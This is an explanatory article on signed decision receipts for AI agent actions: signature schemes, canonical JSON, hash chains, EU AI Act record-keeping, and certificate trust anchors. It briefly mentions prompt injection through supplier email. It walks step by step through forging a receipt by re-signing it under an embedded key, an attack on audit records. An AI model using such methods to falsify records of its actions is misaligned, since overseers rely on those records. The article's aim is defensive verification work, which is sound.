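# Trust anchors and signed decision receipts: how a verifier can check what an automated system says it decided

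## Signed decision receipts and what a digital signature shows

A decision receipt is a signed record that states which system made a decision, what it decided, when, and usually under which policy. Software issues one when an AI agent (a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions) asks to do something with consequences, such as paying a supplier, deleting a database, or sending a file outside the company. The signature is a string of bytes that the signer computes with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check it later without contacting the signer.

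Suppose a manufacturer runs an agent to handle its supplier accounts, and on 14 September 2026 the agent asks to pay a $240,000 invoice. The request goes first to a policy gateway, a program that sits between the agent and the payment service and checks each request against the company's rules. The rules let the agent pay at most $50,000 on its own, so the gateway denies the request and signs a receipt for the denial. The following spring, an auditor gets a file containing the receipt and has to decide what she can conclude from the receipt.

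The manufacturer is the operator, the party that runs the agent and its infrastructure. The issuer is the party whose private key signs the receipt. The payment service is the called service, which would have moved the money, and the auditor is the verifier, the person or program that checks a receipt and relies on the result. One company can fill several of these roles. In the simplest installation, the manufacturer also runs the gateway and holds its key, so it is both operator and issuer.

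*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) specifies a system of this kind. The system intercepts an action before execution, evaluates it against policy and the agent's earlier actions in the session, enforces the decision and records a receipt. Errico assumes that an attacker may already control the software around the model, since that software reads untrusted text such as emails and documents. That is a good reason to keep the signing key away from the agent. *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents* (Sahu, 2026) also does this, by having the enforcement point next to the agent sign the receipts.

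### Hashes, keys and signatures

A hash function turns an input of any length into a short output of fixed length. SHA-256, the usual choice, gives 256 bits, or 64 hexadecimal characters. Changing one character of the input produces an unrelated output, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same output. A hash can therefore identify a document. Anyone who has the hash can check a copy later by hashing it and comparing the two results, which will not match if the copy has been altered.

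A signature scheme has three algorithms. Key generation produces a private key sk, which the signer keeps, and a public key pk, which the signer can share with anyone. Signing takes sk and a message m and returns a signature s. Verification takes pk, m and s and returns true or false. It always returns true if s was produced by signing m with the matching private key.

That would be of little use if other people could also produce values of s that pass. The property that rules this out is called existential unforgeability under chosen-message attack. In such an attack, the attacker knows pk and can get the signer to sign as many messages as he likes, choosing each one after seeing the signatures on the earlier ones. The scheme is unforgeable if, with any feasible amount of computing, he still has only a negligible chance of producing a valid signature on a message that the signer never signed.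 Cryptographers widely believe that Ed25519, the scheme used in most of what follows, has this property.

It is realistic to assume that an attacker has this much power over an agent. Someone who plants instructions in a supplier's email may well be able to make the agent send requests of his choosing, and the gateway will sign a receipt for each. The denials he collects this way do not help him forge an approval, no matter how many he has.

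If Verify(pk, m, s) = true, someone who held or could use the private key matching pk signed m, but the auditor needs much more than that.

The auditor does not yet know who holds the key. The public key is a number, and she needs another source to link it to the manufacturer's gateway. She also does not know whether the message m is true. A gateway with a bug can sign a wrong record, and an operator with the key can sign a denial of a request that no agent made. Sahu warns that whoever obtains the key can produce a well-formed log of events that never happened. The auditor cannot be sure when the receipt was signed either, because the date is part of the message and comes from the signer's own clock. The manufacturer could sign a receipt in February and date it to September. Finally, a signature on one message does not show what else the gateway signed. Five minutes after the denial, the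 gateway may have signed a second receipt that allowed the same payment, and nobody put it in the auditor's file.

### The fields of an access-decision receipt

Farley (2026), in *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control*, defines one of the more detailed formats, known as acta after the Veritas Acta project to which it belongs. Revision 03, of August 2026, describes six types of receipt. The type that fits the invoice is the access-decision receipt, which Farley designed for gateways on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a protocol through which agents call outside tools. The auditor's receipt could look like this, with hashes and signature shortened:

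```json
{
  "payload": {
    "type": "protectmcp:decision",
    "tool_name": "pay_invoice",
    "decision": "deny",
    "reason": "policy_block",
    "policy_digest": "sha256:5e1c…07ab",
    "payload_digest": { "hash": "c94f…31d8", "size": 412 },
    "issued_at": "2026-09-14T09:12:44.310Z",
    "issuer_id": "sb:issuer:7Hq2VnRt9Kcd"
  },
  "signature": {
    "alg": "EdDSA",
    "kid": "sb:issuer:7Hq2VnRt9Kcd",
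    "sig": "8b02…f6e1"
  }
}
```

The payload must contain the type, the tool name, the decision, the time and the issuer's identifier. The decision is `allow`, `deny`, `rate_limit` or `require_approval`. `require_approval` means that the request is waiting for a human. The reason is an optional code. Other optional fields, absent here, give an opaque session identifier, the requesting agent's trust tier and the tier the policy required. Tiers range from `unknown` to `privileged`.

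The $240,000 appears nowhere. Farley forbids issuers to put prompts, tool arguments or API keys into a payload, and the amount is an argument of the call to `pay_invoice`. It can enter only by way of `payload_digest`, which holds the hash and the length of the request. If the auditor gets hold of the original request, she can hash it and compare. If she cannot, the receipt tells her that the gateway refused some payment or other. (The same field may also include a preview of the first 256 characters of the data, which is hard to square with the ban on arguments.)

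A bare hash also does little to hide a value that people can guess. Someone who knows everything in the request except the amount can hash possible amounts until one matches. The standard defence is a salt, a random value hashed along with the data. Farley's optional "commitment mode", in which a receipt carries hashes of its fields and the holder reveals single fields later, requires a salt of at least 16 bytes for each field, but `payload_digest` has no salt. A separate type, the spending-authority receipt, states an amount in the clear but deliberately omits the organisation and the agent, so it would not help an auditor who wants to know what this manufacturer's agent did.

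No field in the access-decision receipt names the agent. The closest is an optional `action_ref`, a hash of the agent's identifier, the kind of action, the permissions it needs and a timestamp. An auditor can't recover these four values from the hash, but if she already knows them, she can check that they match it.

`policy_digest` identifies the rules that the gateway applied. Farley specifies how to compute it, because "a hash of the policy" could be interpreted in several ways. The issuer hashes every policy file separately, lists the file names and hashes in a manifest sorted by name, adds the name of the policy engine, and hashes the manifest in a standard form. The files are hashed separately because, if they were joined first, two files containing `ab` and `c` would give the same hash as two files containing `a` and `bc`. If the manufacturer publishes the files, the auditor can recompute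 the digest and read the $50,000 limit. Otherwise, the digest is only a label, and she has to trust the issuer about which policy applied.

Even a truthful receipt of this type covers only the policy check. Farley insists that an `allow` records permission, and that a verifier must not treat it as evidence that the tool ran. The issuer must write another receipt after execution to record that. Likewise, the denial doesn't show that the invoice went unpaid. Somebody in the accounts department may have paid it by hand that afternoon, and the auditor's receipt would still verify and be true.

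### From JSON to bytes

A signature covers bytes, but JSON, the text format of the receipt, can represent the same data as many different byte strings. Any program that reads JSON will get the same object if `tool_name` and `decision` are in a different order, a line break is added, or 99.5 is written as 99.50. A database that stores a receipt and later writes it out again may make all of these changes. The signature would then fail even though the data is the same.

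Signer and verifier therefore need a rule that turns each object into one agreed string, its canonical form. Farley uses the JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS), published as RFC 8785, which sorts the member names, removes optional whitespace and allows only one way to write each number and string. For the receipt above, the canonical payload begins `{"decision":"deny","issued_at":"2026-09-14T09:12:44.310Z"`. Sahu puts the outer members in a fixed, non-alphabetical order, so a program written for one format cannot check receipts in the other.

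An attacker can also exploit this step. A JSON text can contain two members with the same name, and lenient parsers differ in which one they keep. Suppose someone adds a second `decision` member, with the value `allow`, to the auditor's file. Her verification library might keep the genuine `deny` and report a valid signature, while the program that displays the receipt shows her `allow`. RFC 8785 excludes duplicate names, and Farley requires a conformant implementation so that the bytes verified are the same as the bytes signed.

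### Signing and verifying

To sign the denial, the gateway does the following:

1. It builds the payload.
2. It puts the payload, without the surrounding envelope, into canonical form.
3. It encodes the resulting string as UTF-8 bytes.
4. It signs those bytes with Ed25519, without hashing them beforehand.
5. It writes the 64-byte signature as 128 hexadecimal characters and attaches it, together with the name of the algorithm (`alg`) and the key identifier (`kid`).

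The receipt then travels with the payload as the gateway built it. Nobody transmits the canonical string, since each side can compute it.

The signature covers only the payload, so `alg` and `kid` are unsigned. Changing either one makes verification fail, so an attacker gains nothing by it, but Farley forbids verifiers from treating them as content that the issuer attested. The `kid` identifier also appears in the payload as `issuer_id`, and the two must match.

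Implementations need to agree on exactly what the signature covers. In revision 01 of the draft, one section described signing the SHA-256 hash of the canonical payload, while the procedure elsewhere signed the payload's bytes directly. Programs written from different sections would have rejected each other's valid receipts. Revision 02 corrected this, but a reviewer who built an independent verifier from it found another contradiction about what the signature covers, which revision 03 fixes. Some software also still issues an older, flat form of receipt without a `payload` member. Its signature covers the whole object except the signature itself, so a verifier must first determine which form it has.

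To check the receipt, the auditor's program removes the signature, puts the payload it received into canonical form and encodes the string, as the gateway did. It then looks up the public key for `kid`, either in a list the issuer publishes at a fixed place on its website or among keys the auditor configured beforehand. It can't rely on a key inside the receipt, because whoever wrote the receipt chose that key. Finally, the program verifies the signature with the algorithm named in `alg` and rejects the receipt if verification fails.

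Farley's procedure ends by declaring a receipt that passes "authentic". Signature verification alone can't justify that label, because it also returns true for a receipt signed with a key that a forger generated this morning. The label is justified only if the key lookup leads back to a trust anchor, a public key that the verifier has already decided for herself to trust.

Farley recommends refusing any receipt older than 24 hours when somebody presents it as a permission currently in force. This limit doesn't apply to an auditor checking past events, whose program should simply report the receipt's age.

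### Linking receipts in a hash chain

An issuer can link its receipts in a hash chain, where each record contains the hash of the one before. In the acta format, the link is an optional payload member, `previousReceiptHash`, which holds the SHA-256 hash of the entire preceding receipt, including its signature. Suppose the gateway issued five receipts and the denial is number 3. If someone without the key alters number 3, its signature fails. If they delete it, the hash in number 4 no longer matches the receipt before it, and they cannot correct that hash without invalidating the signature on number 4. Someone with the key can make either change, then recompute the hashes and re-sign every affected receipt so that the chain still verifies. Even someone without the key can remove number 5, the most recent, without leaving a visible flaw. Sahu's version hashes the preceding record byte for byte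 as transmitted, so a program can check the links without canonicalisation and the hash also covers members the program does not recognise.

### Why an ordinary log is not enough

Farley objects to centralised logging services because a malicious or compromised operator can silently alter or omit entries. Sahu extends the objection to application logs, traces and vendors' audit consoles, since the operator whose conduct is in question writes them and can edit them. If the gateway had actually let the $240,000 through, someone at the manufacturer could change `allow` to `deny` in a database row in a minute. *Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence*, a Futurium community post by the developer of another receipt format, adds that more detail doesn't solve the problem, because a reader who distrusts the operator has no more reason to believe a long log than a short one.

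That diagnosis seems right, but the remedy is narrower than the post suggests when it presents a receipt that any stranger can recompute as evidence that no longer depends on its maker. Signing prevents anyone without the key from editing a record undetected, including an intruder in the log database, a storage provider and most employees. Whoever holds the key can still do it. If that is the manufacturer, it can replace an embarrassing approval with a newly signed denial, and the auditor's program will accept the denial. Signing still helps if someone outside the company has a copy of the original approval, because the manufacturer then has to explain two contradictory statements under its own signature. With an unsigned log, the manufacturer could have called the copy a fake.

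### What Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires

Designers of receipts often cite the European Union's AI Act, particularly its record-keeping rule. For example, *Compliance Profile of Signed Action Receipts for AI Agents* (Gomes Marques, 2026) ties individual receipt fields to Articles 12 and 26 of the Act.

According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, high-risk AI systems must technically allow the automatic recording of events over their lifetime. The logs must capture events that help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor both the system after it reaches the market and its operation in use. For remote biometric identification, the logs must record at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Article 19, in the copy at artificialintelligenceact.eu, adds that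 providers must keep such logs for at least six months, to the extent that they control them.

Article 12 does not mention signatures, hashes or protection against tampering, so on its wording alone, an ordinary unsigned log could satisfy it. The Futurium post argues that the Act asks for records a stranger can verify, even where it mentions only documentation. The post's author makes such records, and the text does not support this reading. Gomes Marques's mapping is likewise one designer's proposal for meeting the law. Sahu more carefully observes that the Act requires events to be recorded but does not prescribe an interoperable format that protects the integrity of the records.

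The duty does not apply yet. The EU postponed it in the summer of 2026 because technical standards, national bodies and procedures for assessing conformity were late, according to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Under the amended timetable in the European Union's Official Journal, the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 12, apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by the product laws in Annex I. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. Earlier pages may still give the old deadline of 2 August 2026, as DEV Community's *EU AI Act Article 12 takes effect August 2* (2026) does in its title.

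Article 12 probably would not apply to the manufacturer's agent. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) mentions Annex III uses including employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, and paying a supplier's invoice resembles none of these. The manufacturer is more likely to issue receipts for the auditor than to comply with the Act.

### The standing of the formats

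Most of the receipt formats of 2026 are individual Internet-Drafts, working documents that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body behind many of the internet's technical standards. A draft expires after six months unless its author renews it, and each carries an IETF notice that it should be cited only as work in progress. The IETF's record for revision 02 of Farley's draft listed an individual document with no publication stream and no responsible area director, the official who would see a draft through to publication. Revision 03 expires on 2 March 2027. Sahu's draft, at revision 00, expires two weeks earlier, and *Vaara Receipt* (2026), the format from the Futurium post's author, expires on 25 December 2026.

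Sahu counts at least seven other drafts for signed or chained records of what agents do, and acknowledges that neither the signing nor the chaining is new. Adoption is hard to judge from what the designers report. Farley lists eleven implementations of the acta format, but eight come from Farley's own company or project. The other three (from Microsoft, Amazon's Cedar policy project and the Sigstore logging service) consume, support or timestamp receipts but do not issue them.

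The formats are also still changing. Between June and August 2026, Farley added the decision value `require_approval` and rewrote the rule for computing policy digests. Farley also deleted a field meant to identify the program that had verified a receipt, because nobody can add anything to a receipt after the issuer has signed it. Farley defines no field for a version number, so an auditor who opens the manufacturer's file in the spring of 2027 will have to find out from another source which revision the gateway followed.

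## Why a receipt checked against its own key proves nothing

A verifier that relies on a public key embedded in a receipt learns nothing about who made the receipt. The receipt is still the most convenient place to put the key. The auditor needs the gateway's public key to check the receipt for the refused invoice, and if the receipt includes it, she can do this offline, without having dealt with the manufacturer, even years after the manufacturer has taken down its website. Farley describes acta receipts as self-contained objects that people can store, send and verify independently, and a programmer who takes this literally will include the key.

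### Forging the invoice receipt

Suppose an employee in the accounts department paid the $240,000 by hand and wants it to look as if the gateway had approved the payment. The auditor's file passes through his hands before she gets it. He has never had access to the gateway's private key, but this gateway writes its public key into every payload, in a field called `public_key`, and the auditor's program uses whatever key it finds there. He does the following:

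1. He changes `decision` from `deny` to `allow` and deletes the optional `reason`.
2. He generates a new Ed25519 key pair, which takes a fraction of a second.
3. He overwrites the gateway's key in `public_key` with his own public key.
4. He puts the payload into canonical form and signs the bytes with his own private key.
5. He replaces the gateway's signature with his.

The receipt now looks like this:

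```json
{
  "payload": {
    "type": "protectmcp:decision",
    "tool_name": "pay_invoice",
    "decision": "allow",
    "policy_digest": "sha256:5e1c…07ab",
    "payload_digest": { "hash": "c94f…31d8", "size": 412 },
    "issued_at": "2026-09-14T09:12:44.310Z",
    "issuer_id": "sb:issuer:7Hq2VnRt9Kcd",
    "public_key": "d07e…4b19"
  },
  "signature": {
    "alg": "EdDSA",
    "kid": "sb:issuer:7Hq2VnRt9Kcd",
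    "sig": "31fa…90c2"
  }
}
```

The auditor's program puts the payload into canonical form, reads the key from `public_key` and finds the signature valid. All the required fields are present, `allow` is a permitted value, and `issuer_id` matches `kid`. The employee did not change the two digests, so if the auditor has the policy files and the original request, their hashes match as well. She may notice that the policy caps payments at $50,000 and that the gateway apparently let $240,000 through. She would probably conclude that the gateway had malfunctioned and look for a bug.

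The identifier could expose the employee. In the format that Farley recommends, it ends with the first 12 characters of the public key, written in Base58 (an encoding that uses letters and digits), and the gateway's identifier does not match the employee's key. However, the format is only a recommendation, and no step of Farley's verification procedure compares the identifier with the key. Even if the auditor's program did compare them, the employee could write his own identifier in both places. This would work unless the auditor already knew the gateway's identifier from another source, in which case the identifier would in effect serve as a short trust anchor. The employee would then need a key that starts with the same 12 characters, which would take around 4 × 10²⁰ attempts to find.

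A hash chain does not stop him either, because he can put his key into the later receipts too and rebuild the chain.

The employee did not break Ed25519, because he did not forge a signature under the gateway's key. Including the key in the signed part of the receipt doesn't stop him, because he replaces the key before signing.

### What the check does to the auditor's odds

"Proves nothing" has an exact meaning here. Suppose the auditor believes, before running any check, that nine in ten receipts like this one are genuine and the tenth is a forgery, so the odds are 9 to 1. Bayes' theorem gives her odds after a valid result:

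P(genuine | valid) / P(forged | valid) = [P(valid | genuine) / P(valid | forged)] × [P(genuine) / P(forged)]

The factor in the first pair of square brackets is the likelihood ratio, which compares how often genuine and forged receipts pass. With an embedded key, genuine and forged receipts both pass, because a forger can always produce a valid signature, however well Ed25519 is implemented. Both probabilities are 1, so the ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 9 to 1.

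(Strictly speaking, the ratio may be slightly below 1. Some genuine receipts suffer damage in storage, whereas a forger can test his work before sending it. If 2% of genuine receipts arrive damaged, the ratio is 0.98, and a pass is very weak evidence of forgery.)

This assumes that every forger re-signs the receipt. If half of them edited the text and left the old signature in place, P(valid | forged) would be 0.5, the ratio would be 2, and a pass would raise the odds to 18 to 1. The check does catch forgers who don't re-sign, but it would be unwise to count on that mistake, because generating a key and signing a receipt take only one function call each in Farley's sample code.

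Now suppose the auditor got the gateway's public key from an independent source before the file arrived, and her program ignores any key in the receipt. The employee's forgery fails. An outsider's forgery can pass only if he has stolen the private key, because his chance of forging a signature without it is negligible. If she puts the chance that he has stolen it at one in a thousand, the likelihood ratio against an outsider is 1,000.

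A false record signed by the legitimate holder of the key still passes every time, so it makes sense to split the forgeries into two groups. Suppose the auditor starts with a 90% probability that the record is true, 5% that an outsider forged it and 5% that the holder of the key signed a false one:

| Origin of the record | Before the check | After a pass with the embedded key | After a pass with an anchored key |
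|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway, truthfully | 90% | 90% | 94.7% |
| Outsider | 5% | 5% | 0.005% |
| Holder of the key, falsely | 5% | 5% | 5.3% |

I made up the starting percentages, but the pattern does not depend on them.

Whatever probabilities the auditor starts with, checking the receipt against an anchored key nearly rules out forgery by an outsider. It doesn't change the odds between a truthful gateway and a lying key holder, which are 18 to 1 in this example. In the simplest installation the manufacturer holds the key, so nearly all the remaining doubt is about the company she is auditing.

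Farley claims that people who do not trust the issuer can verify receipts, but only if the key comes from outside the signed payload. Even then, they can confirm only that the issuer signed the record, not that it is true.

### How the acta format acquired its ban on embedded keys

In revision 01 of the acta draft, from April 2026, Farley already recommended looking up the key on the issuer's website, but the verification steps did not forbid a program from using the key in the receipt.

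Veritas Acta's own verification program, *@veritasacta/verify*, carried the slogan "No accounts, no API calls, no trust required" at the time. Its self-test checked a valid receipt, a valid bundle of three, and a tampered receipt, which the program rejected because the signature did not match. The self-test did not cover a forger who tampers with a receipt and then re-signs it with his own key, which would produce a matching signature.

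Veritas Acta credits the discovery to an outside developer, desiorac, who raised the problem publicly in pull request 459 (a proposed code change) of another project, Bindu, before anyone reported it privately. Veritas Acta accepted the public disclosure as legitimate and says it responded with version 0.4.0 within a week.

From that version on, the program rejects keys inside the payload by default. Users have to supply the key, give the address of a key list or configure a trust anchor. When it announced the change, Veritas Acta explained that an attacker who can modify the payload can also substitute the key. *bindu-scopeblind*, a package prepared for a design review with Bindu's maintainers in the week of 22 April 2026, also accepts only external keys.

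The program now stops with exit code 2 when a receipt relies on an embedded key. Veritas Acta explains in the documentation of a later version that code 1 means proven tampering and code 2 means the program cannot determine the result, for example because a key is missing. Code 2 seems right here, because a receipt with an embedded key may well be genuine, and a likelihood ratio of 1 is not evidence either way.

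Under section 9.5 of revision 03 of the draft, verifiers must not accept a key from inside the receipt, whether the field is called `public_key`, `verification_key`, `verification_jwk` or something equivalent, unless an authenticated source independently vouches for that key. Farley added this rule in revision 02 and attributes it to a "public stress-test" of revision 01. A receipt may still contain a key, and a program may compare it with one it already trusts. Farley also recommends that programs report where the key came from, so that readers can judge the result. During a migration period, a program may offer an option to accept embedded keys, but the option must be off by default and display a warning, and the developer must remove it in a later release.

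Farley calls a signature that verifies under an attacker's key "strictly worse than no signature at all" because it gives false assurance. The likelihood ratio alone does not support "worse", since a ratio of 1 means the signature gives the auditor no more evidence than an unsigned file would. The claim is about how people react. An auditor who would probably call the manufacturer to ask about an unsigned text file might not call if she saw the words "signature valid".

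The rule also comes with negative test vectors, which are sample receipts that a correct verifier must refuse. *agent-governance-testvectors*, published by Farley's company, ScopeBlind, tests whether independent programs accept the receipts that the others produce from the same input, policy and test keys. Such tests cannot reveal the embedded-key flaw, because a verifier that accepted everything would pass them. According to Farley, the negative vectors cover four layouts: the flat form, the structured form with a separate payload, a "Passport-style" envelope, and a receipt that embeds a complete JSON Web Key (a standard object that describes a key). A developer who blocked `public_key` in one layout could easily overlook a key stored differently in another.

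### Embedded keys in other tools

Veritas Acta's own program still accepts embedded keys despite the ban. Version 0.9.3, of July 2026, also checks records from ScopeBlind Gate, a product that tests financial trades against a mandate before they go ahead. These records carry their own `verification_key`, and the first command in the documentation checks one without any outside key. Veritas Acta says that a valid result proves "cryptographic authenticity", then advises users to supply the expected key if they want assurance about identity. Gate records have their own format, so checking them this way may not technically violate the acta draft, but the employee's forgery would work on them just as well. In the same documentation, Veritas Acta correctly says of another type of record that an embedded key shows that the signature is internally consistent, but not who controls the key.

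The program can also issue a statement that the user ran the official, unmodified version. The user signs the statement, and the user's public key comes with it. Anyone who modifies the program can make it mark this statement `canonical: true`, and the statement would still verify under the key supplied with it. Veritas Acta says that counterfeit versions are detectable because they produce statements marked `canonical: false`, but this holds only if whoever modified the program left that line unchanged.

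AgentGuard, a vendor, offers a web page where anyone can paste in a receipt and check it with either its embedded key or a key they supply. AgentGuard says a pass proves that the receipt hasn't changed since it was signed. The forged invoice receipt hasn't changed since the employee signed it either.

Crabbox, a tool that can sign records of the commands it runs, also verifies each record with the key embedded in it, but it marks every result `trust=self-signed`. Each result includes the key's fingerprint (a short hash that identifies the key), and the documentation tells users to confirm the fingerprint with the signer through another channel.

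The same mistake can occur outside receipts. Cantina found it in Pay, a macOS wallet program that passes secret key material to a small helper program stored on disk. Pay first checked that the helper had a valid code signature, but not whose signature it was. An attacker running as the same user could replace the helper with a different program, signed without any verified identity, and it would pass the check. Pay could then have given that program the wallet's keys.

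### What a self-signed receipt does show

A receipt checked against its own key still shows that someone with the matching private key signed it, so "proves nothing" is too strong as a claim about every use.

The signature detects accidental damage. If a disk error changes one character of the receipt after signing, verification fails. A plain SHA-256 hash stored next to the receipt would detect the same damage.

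A signature also links records, which a hash cannot do. If two receipts verify under the same public key, both were signed with the same private key. Suppose the auditor's file holds 200 receipts, of which 199 verify under one key and the invoice receipt under another. She still does not know who owns either key, but she has a good reason to ask about the invoice receipt. The employee could avoid this by re-signing all 200 with his own key. But if she had kept some receipts from last year's audit, she would see that the key had changed, because he cannot sign with the old one. Different keys do not show that different people signed, since anyone can generate as many keys as they like.

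The strongest objection to the slogan is that other parties may hold copies of receipts. Suppose the gateway sent the payment service a copy of the denial on 14 September, and the manufacturer later gives the auditor an approval of the same request. If both verify under the same key, someone with the private key signed two contradictory records. The payment service could not have forged the denial, because it does not have the private key. The manufacturer can hardly claim that the key is someone else's, because it submitted the approval as its own. The auditor can therefore detect the contradiction without a trust anchor, provided she knows that the approval came from the manufacturer.

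This depends on the manufacturer reusing the key. If it signs the approval with a new key, it can say that it has never seen the old one. The payment service could have generated the old key and forged the denial, so the likelihood ratio is back to 1. A self-signed record held by someone else therefore commits the signer only if the signer has acknowledged the key or later relies on it.

### Trust on first use

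A verifier who expects many receipts from the same source can save the key from the first one and accept later receipts only if they use the same key. This is called trust on first use. SSH, the standard program for logging in to remote computers, commonly works this way. It prompts the user to accept a server's key on the first connection, saves the key, and warns the user if the server later presents a different one.

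The payment service can then tell that today's receipt comes from the same key as the first, even though it might not know who runs the gateway. Similarly, an agent reaches the `signed-known` tier in Farley's trust tiers by presenting a validly signed description of itself that contains its public key. Farley calls the resulting identity "pseudonymous but consistent".

This protection depends on the first contact. Let f be the probability that an attacker supplied the first key. A later forgery by that attacker passes only if he supplied that key, so P(valid | forged) = f. A genuine receipt passes only if he did not, so P(valid | genuine) = 1 − f. The likelihood ratio is therefore (1 − f)/f. If f is 1%, the ratio is 99, compared with 1 for an embedded key on its own. If f is 50%, the ratio is also 1. If the attacker did supply the first key, the verifier will accept his receipts and reject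 the genuine ones.

For the payment service, which deals with the gateway every day, f may be small. The auditor is in a worse position. She receives one file, which the employee had before she did, and she uses the key only once, so she has no earlier contact to compare it with.

She can still check the key afterwards by calling the manufacturer on a number she already had and asking someone responsible for the gateway to read out its key's fingerprint. If it matches the fingerprint of the key in the file, the signature protects her against forgery by an outsider as well as if she had had the key from the start. If it doesn't, she has found the employee's forgery.

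## How a verifier obtains a trust anchor

When the auditor phones the manufacturer to check a key's fingerprint, she relies on having the right phone number. She may have copied it from last year's file, and whoever compiled that file may have copied it from a letterhead. Downloading the gateway's key from the manufacturer's website raises the same problem. Her browser authenticates the site with a certificate, a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular name. To check the certificate, the browser needs the public key of the certificate authority (CA), the organisation that signed it. That CA may offer a certificate from another CA for its own key, and the browser would have to check that one too.

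The regress has to stop at a trust anchor, a key the verifier accepts without asking for a further signature. It may have come with her browser, or the manufacturer's finance director may have handed it to her on paper. A self-signed certificate does not stop the regress, because the holder signs it with the private key that matches the public key inside, so it is just an embedded key in another format.

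Cooper's *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Certificate and Certificate Revocation List (CRL) Profile*, the internet's certificate standard since 2008, makes the trust anchor an input to the checking procedure. The anchor consists of a name, a public key and the key's algorithm, and the verifier trusts it because it arrived by "some trustworthy out-of-band procedure". The checks that follow cannot tell a good anchor from a bad one. Cooper calls the choice of anchor "a matter of policy".

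*Trust Anchor Management Requirements* (Reddy and Wallace, 2010) defines a trust anchor as a public key together with data that limit what its holder is authoritative for. Anchors have "only local significance", so a key that the auditor's browser trusts need not be an anchor for anyone else. Under this definition, a verifier can use an anchor to verify the first certificate in a series or to verify an object directly. The gateway's own key can therefore be the anchor, which is the simplest arrangement for a single auditor with a single client.

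### Limiting what an anchor is accepted for

A trust store is a device's collection of trust anchors. Adding a key to the store often authorises that key for everything any program uses the store for. Reddy and Wallace give the example of a timestamp authority, a service that signs the time at which it received a piece of data. If someone installs the authority's key to check timestamps, another program that shares the store will also accept certificates signed with that key. The common remedy is to keep separate stores for separate purposes.

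The auditor could easily make this mistake by having her receipt checker use her operating system's store. The checker would then accept dozens of CAs that are there to authenticate websites, and any of them could certify a key as belonging to a payment gateway. A chip maker's root, which belongs in a store for checking hardware reports, shouldn't be in the receipt checker's store either. A suitable entry would accept one key, only for access-decision receipts from the manufacturer's invoice gateway.

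Software might not enforce limits placed on a trust anchor. *Trust Anchor Format* (Ashmore and Wallace, 2010) defines a structure that lets an anchor carry them, but Cooper requires only that a program use the anchor's name and key, and lets it process or ignore any limits. The IETF's *Using Trust Anchor Constraints during Certification Path Processing* supplies the missing rules for programs that choose to enforce them. An auditor who writes a limit into her configuration should test it with a receipt that the limit ought to exclude.

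### Checking a path of three certificates

A certification path is a sequence of certificates that leads from the anchor to the key in question. Suppose that Larkfield, a fictional CA, vouches for the manufacturer, and the auditor has accepted Larkfield's root key as an anchor. On 12 April 2027 she receives these certificates with the invoice receipt:

| Holder of the certificate | Signed by | Valid | Limits |
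|---|---|---|---|
| Larkfield Business CA | Larkfield Root | January 2022 to December 2031 | May issue certificates, with at most one more CA below it |
| Manufacturer CA | Larkfield Business CA | January 2026 to December 2028 | May issue certificates, with no CA below it, for domain names under `maker.example` |
| `gateway.maker.example` | Manufacturer CA | June 2026 to May 2027 | May not issue certificates |

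The table omits the root because Cooper does not count the trust anchor as part of the path, even if it is supplied as a self-signed certificate.

The auditor's program keeps track of four things: the key it will use next, the issuer's name it expects next, the names that are still permitted, and how many more CAs the path may contain. It takes the first key and name from the anchor. The CA count starts at the length of the path, here 3. For each certificate, the program then checks that:

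1. the signature verifies under the current key;
2. today's date falls within the validity period;
3. the issuer has not revoked the certificate, which means withdrawing it before it expires;
4. the issuer's name is the expected one;
5. the holder's names are within the permitted set and outside any excluded set.

If more certificates follow, the program also checks that the current one marks its holder as a CA, that any stated key usage includes signing certificates, and that the CA count is above zero. It then lowers the count by one, applies any tighter limit, and uses the holder's name and key as those of the next issuer.

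With Larkfield Business CA, the count falls from 3 to 2, and then to 1 because of the limit of one further CA. The program then uses that CA's key to check the Manufacturer CA's certificate. The count falls to 0, and from here on only domain names under `maker.example` are permitted. The gateway's certificate verifies under the Manufacturer CA's key, and its name is permitted. Because this certificate is the last in the path, the program does not check whether the gateway may issue certificates. The program returns the gateway's public key, which the auditor uses to verify the signature on the denial.

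The employee from the accounts department cannot get this procedure to accept his own key. If he writes a certificate in the Manufacturer CA's name, the signature check fails. If he stole the gateway's private key and used it to sign a certificate for another key, the program would still reject the path, because the gateway is not a CA and the count is already 0. Even the Manufacturer CA can't obtain a valid path for a domain name that belongs to the payment service.

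It could, however, issue a certificate with the payment service's company name. Cooper applies name constraints separately to each type of name, so a limit on domain names does not restrict company names. If the auditor's program displays the company name, the constraint does not protect her. She also has to decide which name she expects at the end of the path, because another Larkfield customer's certificate might pass every check and give her a valid path to the wrong company. Cooper allows a program to require a particular form of name in the last certificate, but this is an addition to the standard procedure.

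A certificate may also list policy identifiers, which indicate the rules under which the CA issued it. The auditor could insist on a policy that requires the CA to verify a company's registration. With Cooper's original method of combining these policies along a path, the work could grow exponentially, and an attacker could exploit this to overload a verifier. Benjamin (2024) replaced that method with a faster one that gives the same results.

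#### Dates, revocation and a shortcut to avoid

Cooper's procedure checks a certificate path against the current date by default. The auditor's check passes in April, but it would fail in June 2027 because the gateway's certificate will have expired, even though it was valid when the gateway signed the denial. A program may offer to check the path as of 14 September 2026, the date the gateway gave for its signature. The auditor would then be trusting the gateway for that date unless she has an independent timestamp.

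Revocation also becomes harder to check over time. A CA can publish a certificate revocation list, a signed list of the certificates it has withdrawn. The list must include every revoked certificate that has not yet expired, but the CA may remove a certificate from the list after it expires. An auditor who downloads the latest list in 2028 might therefore not find a revocation from 2026. Both receipt drafts are meant to allow offline checking, but the auditor can work offline only if she collected the lists beforehand, and those lists will not show later revocations.

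She could shorten the path by accepting the Manufacturer CA's key as an anchor. The signatures would still verify, but her program would no longer process the certificate that limits the Manufacturer CA to `maker.example`. Reddy and Wallace warn about losing constraints this way. To keep the limit, she would have to attach it to the new anchor and make sure her program enforced it.

### Where the first key comes from

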